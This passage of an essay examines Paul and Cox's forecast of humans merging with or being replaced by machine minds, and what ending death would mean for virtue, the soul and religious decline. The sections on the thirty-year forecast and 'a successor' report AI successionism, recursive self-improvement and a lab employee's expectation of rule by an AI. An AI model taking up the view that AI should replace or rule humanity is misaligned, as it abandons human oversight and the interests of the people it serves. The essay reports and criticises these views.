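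The reply to Rubin therefore depends on how harsh the competition among machine minds would be. People could keep what they valued and change the rest if it were mild, but only what helped them compete if it were severe. Paul and Cox's own image of a more competitive organism driving out biological humans counts against them, because it is hard to see why the competition would stop once those humans were gone, or why it would spare the newly uploaded.

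### The forecast after thirty years

The publisher wrote in 1996 that the replacement of human intelligence would probably come "within the lifespan of many who are alive today". A child born that year would turn 80 in 2076, so the forecast runs to the 2070s or later, and it is too early to call it wrong. The publisher's forecast gives no date for mind transfer.

Machine intelligence has advanced much faster than mind transfer. The AI systems of 2026 converse fluently, write software and prove new theorems. Most are artificial neural networks, which borrow from the brain the general idea of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training program sets those strengths by repeated correction on enormous amounts of data, not by measuring a person's brain. In *After Life*, Moravec wrote that such networks were best at the kind of simple learning that slugs do, but allowed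 that they could solve the whole problem given enough time.

Some of the people closest to the technology now expect AI to take over soon. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many circles in San Francisco talk about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next, as perhaps only months away. An employee of a large AI lab told her that once superintelligence exists, he sees no alternative to rule by an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent. These expectations may prove wrong, but they do not depend on scanning a brain, as mind transfer does, and Mineault judged that nobody has uploaded even a fly.

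Paul and Cox expected three technologies to combine. Replacement may need only one of them, computing, while merger also needs a way to read an individual human brain. If machines overtook people in the 2030s but brain reading did not arrive until the 2080s, most people who were adults in the 2030s would die before they could transfer their minds. Later generations could transfer only if the machines, or whoever controlled them, allowed it.

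Powerful AI could also shorten that gap by speeding up neuroscience. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on the possibility of a century of medical progress in a few years. Amodei adds that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Powerful AI would then come first, and humans would merge with machines soon afterwards. Moravec wanted people to transfer their minds to machines so that they would not spend their long lives "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk.

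### Today's advocates of a successor

Some people in AI now argue openly for replacement. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium about a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Former congressman Brad Carson said at the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and the organizer, Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed.

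Torres argues that focusing on this group draws attention away from another, whose members want future machine minds to be transformed versions of existing people. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and who signed up with a company that hopes to digitize his brain after death. Torres opposes both groups and expects biological humans to die out either way, because they would use resources without being useful to their successors. This prediction assumes that the successors would keep only what was useful to them, which is more doubtful if some of them used to be human and still had relatives among the remaining biological humans. Parts of Paul's 2015 essay would appeal to each group. He recommends uploading to people who do not want to become obsolete, but he sees no reason to give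 *Homo sapiens* exceptional protection, especially if its successors are conscious.

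## What the end of death would do to human nature and religion

Paul and Cox describe the human condition in a passage that Rubin quotes in The New Atlantis: "First we suffer, then we die. This is the great human dilemma." Strictly speaking, a dilemma is a choice between two bad options, and people can't choose between suffering and dying. Mind transfer would let them choose whether to keep a body that suffers and dies or leave it.

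Paul and Cox treat death as a fault in a machine. If a person is a physical mechanism, suffering and death have physical causes that engineers can in principle remove. Doctors already remove some of them, and Rubin concedes that there is no obvious line between fighting a disease with drugs and fighting it with tiny machines. But doctors usually try to restore patients to normal human health, which Paul and Cox consider inadequate because healthy people also suffer and die.

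Suffering and death need different remedies, however. A faithful emulation of Ruth would escape her failing body but keep her grief and fears, because these belong to the mind the engineers copied. If nobody changed them, she might suffer for thousands of years instead of eighty. To end her suffering, engineers would have to alter what she wants and how she feels. Moravec, whom Rubin also quotes, resented his own "very insistent drives", which took enormous effort to satisfy and never stayed satisfied. An engineer could remove such drives, but doing so would somewhat weaken Ruth's claim to have survived.

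### Does virtue need death?

Rubin replies that love, excellence, courage and charity are "inseparable from human finitude". He doesn't argue for this at length, but examples show what he means. A firefighter who enters a burning house shows courage because she might die. If her mind had been backed up the night before, she would risk only a day's memories. Charity requires people in need, and part of a parent's love is giving up years that will not come back. ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a discussion paper from an Australian organisation for Christianity and science, similarly describes human flourishing as a matter of justice, sacrifice and mercy. It would be hard to show mercy if nobody suffered or did wrong.

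But mortality is only one part of finitude. Even with backups, a machine mind could still be destroyed or lose friends, and its knowledge and energy would be limited. The firefighter could still show courage by risking pain or disgrace. Ending ageing would therefore leave most of the conditions for Rubin's virtues in place, though ending all suffering would threaten them much more.

Even if some virtues depended on mortality, that would not make involuntary death good. Many cancer patients show courage, but nobody concludes that oncologists should stop treating them. To defend death on these grounds, a critic would have to show that the virtues are worth more than everything people lose by dying, and that this justifies refusing survival to someone who wants it.

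Rubin does not go that far. He wants technology to relieve real hardships, but he objects to the idea that failing bodies are our only problem and better minds our only aspiration. He tells a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and is granted his deepest wish, to go on being a carter in the World to Come. The story is a good answer to the assumption that everybody wants a superior mind. It is a weaker objection to mind transfer itself, because the carter does want to go on living as the man he already was, and an emulation that ran at ordinary speed, with a simulated horse and cart, might let him do that.

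### A physical mind and the soul

The publisher promised an "often irreverent" look at religion's future in the press release that Enigl forwarded, which shows that religion was a selling point. The release does not identify the doctrines Paul and Cox attacked or describe what they predicted for the churches.

Paul and Cox challenge religion more clearly with their premise that the mind is wholly physical. If they are right, no soul leaves the body at death, so religion has no soul to save. And if engineers can replicate a mind, people can seek from a clinic the survival they once hoped God would give them. Rubin describes immortal life as "once reserved for the gods alone", and Paul and Cox promise it in this world rather than in an afterlife.

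The idea that mind transfer would end religion combines three claims: that uploading conflicts with doctrines of the soul, that it would remove a motive for belief, and that religion would therefore decline. A technology could contradict a doctrine without reducing church attendance, and attendance could also fall for reasons unrelated to the technology.

The conflict over the soul has more to do with physicalism than with uploading. Suppose Ruth's emulation wakes up, tells her old jokes and says her prayers. A physicalist will conclude that she never needed a soul. A believer in souls can answer that the machine only imitates her, or that God has given it a soul, and no test of its behaviour could show who is right. Successful uploading would make the soul less useful as an explanation of memory and character, but it would not disprove that souls exist.

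Villegas (2023), in *The Desire to Upload*, a theology dissertation, reaches a compatible conclusion about transhumanism, the movement to radically change the human condition through technology. He argues that its real conflict with Christian theology is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history and directs human activity. Transhumanists could therefore find common ground with Christians who take a naturalist view. On this view, the provocative word in Paul and Cox's first chapter is "exclusively", because a Christian could accept that brains produce minds, and even that machines might, without accepting that nature is all there is.

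### Resurrection by other means

Forecasts like Paul and Cox's also have much in common with Christianity. Steinhart compares the utopia they promise to the Christian millennium, a long age of peace and prosperity, with technology as the messiah. He likens the artificial bodies that people would move into to the glorified bodies of the resurrection, free of disease and death. He treats these ideas as a distinct religious system that could compete with others, although its adherents are usually atheists, and he thinks it superficial to dismiss them as a Christian heresy.

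The religion scholar Robert Geraci finds an older model in Jewish and Christian apocalypses, texts that reveal the coming end of the present world. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see the same pattern in believers in mind uploading, who divide the universe into mind and body, or software and hardware. These believers feel alienated from bodies that learn slowly and then die, and they expect to enter a glorious new world once uploaded.

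Geraci found this pattern mainly in Moravec and Kurzweil, but parts of it fit Paul and Cox. Their line "First we suffer, then we die" expresses alienation, and their coming age of "human beings transcended" sounds like the new world. The division between mind and body fits less well, because they are physicalists. Steinhart says such writers reject dualism, and he compares the mind to the shape of a ball. Another ball can have the same shape, even though the shape is not a separate thing inside the ball.

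These parallels suggest that people might place their religious hopes in technology instead of giving them up. Geraci and Robinson argue that engineers who promise immortality are doing "religious work" and competing with other religions, not removing religion from the world. The parallels do not make the forecasts false, because even a company that had cured ageing would sound like the religions that first promised to defeat death.

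Many Christians would deny that the two promises are equivalent. According to Mind Matters' *Technology as the New God, Before Whom All Others Bow*, Christianity holds that the material world cannot save anyone and that immortality must be a gift from a transcendent Other. An emulation that depends on electricity and regular maintenance is still part of the material world, so it would not be immortality in this sense.

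Another objection is that a copied mind is not a resurrected person. Christians hope that God will raise Ruth herself, whereas the clinic builds something that has her memories. Someone who believes in souls has a clear answer to the duplicate case, because at most one of the two Ruths has her soul. The case is harder for Christians who think people are wholly physical, because God could presumably rebuild Ruth twice, which would raise the same puzzle. They can trust God to make only one, but then they are relying on God's choice rather than a better theory of identity. The objection is therefore strongest for people who already reject Paul and Cox's premise.

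Resurrection also includes people who are already dead. Ruth's emulation could not meet her mother, who died before anyone could scan a brain. Some writers have proposed a way to bring back such people, which Steinhart calls archaeological resurrection and finds in Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. A vast computer would reconstruct every past person from traces left in the universe and run them again. This works only if the universe keeps a complete record of each mind, which is a big assumption.

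Uploading would weaken one motive for belief, the fear of one's own death, but leave others largely intact. A widow might still hope to see her husband again, and a victim might still want divine justice. Belief may also reduce the demand for uploading. According to Villegas, transhumanists use "deathism" for any culture that normalizes or excuses death, and often apply it to religions that promise an afterlife. They complain that such religions help people cope with death when people should be fighting it. If they are right, most early uploaders will be people who had already stopped believing, and those who most firmly expect heaven will be among the last to upload.

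### Paul's later explanation of religious decline

Gregory Paul went on to write a great deal about why religion declines. In a 2002 article in the secularist magazine *Free Inquiry*, he surveyed possible causes but, as he later admitted, reached no definite conclusion. He developed his theory after that, so it would be a mistake to read it into the 1996 book.

That theory relies mainly on social conditions. Paul and Zuckerman (2007), in *Why the Gods Are Not Winning*, argue that a country's level of religious belief results from its social, political and especially economic circumstances. Where people have health care and little fear of financial ruin, they stop seeking supernatural protection. In the United States, where an illness or a lost job can bankrupt a middle-class family, far more people still seek it.

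In *The Chronic Dependence of Popular Religiosity upon Dysfunctional Psychosociological Conditions*, Paul (2009) tested the idea on prosperous democracies. He combined 25 indicators, including homicide, lifespan and poverty, into a score for how well each society was doing, then compared it with a secularism score based on seven measures, such as prayer, church attendance and belief in an afterlife. The correlation was about 0.7, so differences in one score could account for about half of the differences in the other. Without the United States, an extreme case, that share fell to about a quarter.

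Paul considers fear of death "at best" a secondary cause of religious belief, which operates only when social and economic conditions are bad enough. He points out that most French, Swedish and Japanese people have abandoned religion, although they will die just as surely as Americans. If fear of death were the main cause of belief, they would still be religious. In a later essay for *Free Inquiry*, Paul calls democracy, middle-class security and a scientific outlook a "triple threat" to faith. In this account, science weakens faith by shaping how people explain the world, rather than by offering a possible way to live forever.

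Paul's comparison undercuts the claim that uploading would bring religion down. It shows that mortality is not enough to keep a country religious, since whole nations can evidently stop believing in heaven without a technological substitute. But everyone in his sample was mortal, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to the remaining believers if mortality ended.

The evidence has other limits. According to The Immanent Frame's *Secularity and prosperity* (2009), Paul stressed that he had found a correlation but had not established its cause. Moreno-Riaño, Smith and Mach had already questioned how he measured and compared religiosity in an earlier study. The pattern is also less clear outside rich democracies. In RealClearWorld's *The Global Decline of Religion* (2021), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart recalls that people became more religious between 1981 and 2007 in 33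 of the 49 countries he studied with Pippa Norris, including several rich ones. Inglehart then argued that religion was now in global decline, but Chapman University's *Is There a New Religious Revival?* (2026) argues that a revival is beginning.

The best support for the idea that uploading would weaken religion comes from an argument against secularization theory. According to Pitzer College's *3 Big Numbers That Tell the Story of Secularization in America*, the sociologist Rodney Stark argued that secularization cannot occur because religion addresses certain human needs and fears. If he was right about the fears, a technology that removed the fear of death, one of the greatest, ought to weaken religion. Paul's theory gives much less reason to expect this.

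### Believers who welcome the technology

Some religious people already want what Paul and Cox describe. In a survey that Villegas cites, 62% of transhumanists called themselves atheist or agnostic, but 24% said they were religious or spiritual. Steinhart lists several explicitly religious groups, including the Terasem Movement and the Mormon Transhumanist Association. *Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2019) presents religious transhumanists as an example of how religion might evolve instead of dying. Believers within one tradition can disagree sharply about this. A writer in Meridian Magazine, a Latter-day Saint publication, thinks the quest for technological immortality looks like a clear example of what Jesus called losing one's life by trying to save it.

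*A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings* (Mercer, 2020) makes the most developed Christian case for acceptance. In the first century, some Christians held that Gentile men had to be circumcised before joining the church. The apostle Paul argued that God's grace did not require an altered body, and his side won. Mercer suggests that a church that once made room for an unexpected kind of believer could do so again. He proposes that God creates through human beings, so an uploaded mind could count as one of God's creatures. He leaves open whether such a mind would have free will and whether it would be sinful by nature, as Christians believe humans are.

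This approach largely avoids the dispute over identity. Even if Ruth died in the scanner, the emulation could still be somebody, and a church could welcome it as a new person without deciding whether it was Ruth. Mercer's argument shows that Christian doctrine has room for uploaded minds, but not that many Christians would accept them or that uploaded minds would want to join a church.

Gregory Paul's theory suggests that machine minds' interest in religion would depend on how secure they felt. Emulations that owned their hardware and had little to fear might drift away from it as casually as the Swedes did. But if machine minds had to compete as fiercely as Moravec expected, or if a company could switch them off for missing a payment, they would be far less secure than most Swedes, and Paul argues that insecure people tend to pray.
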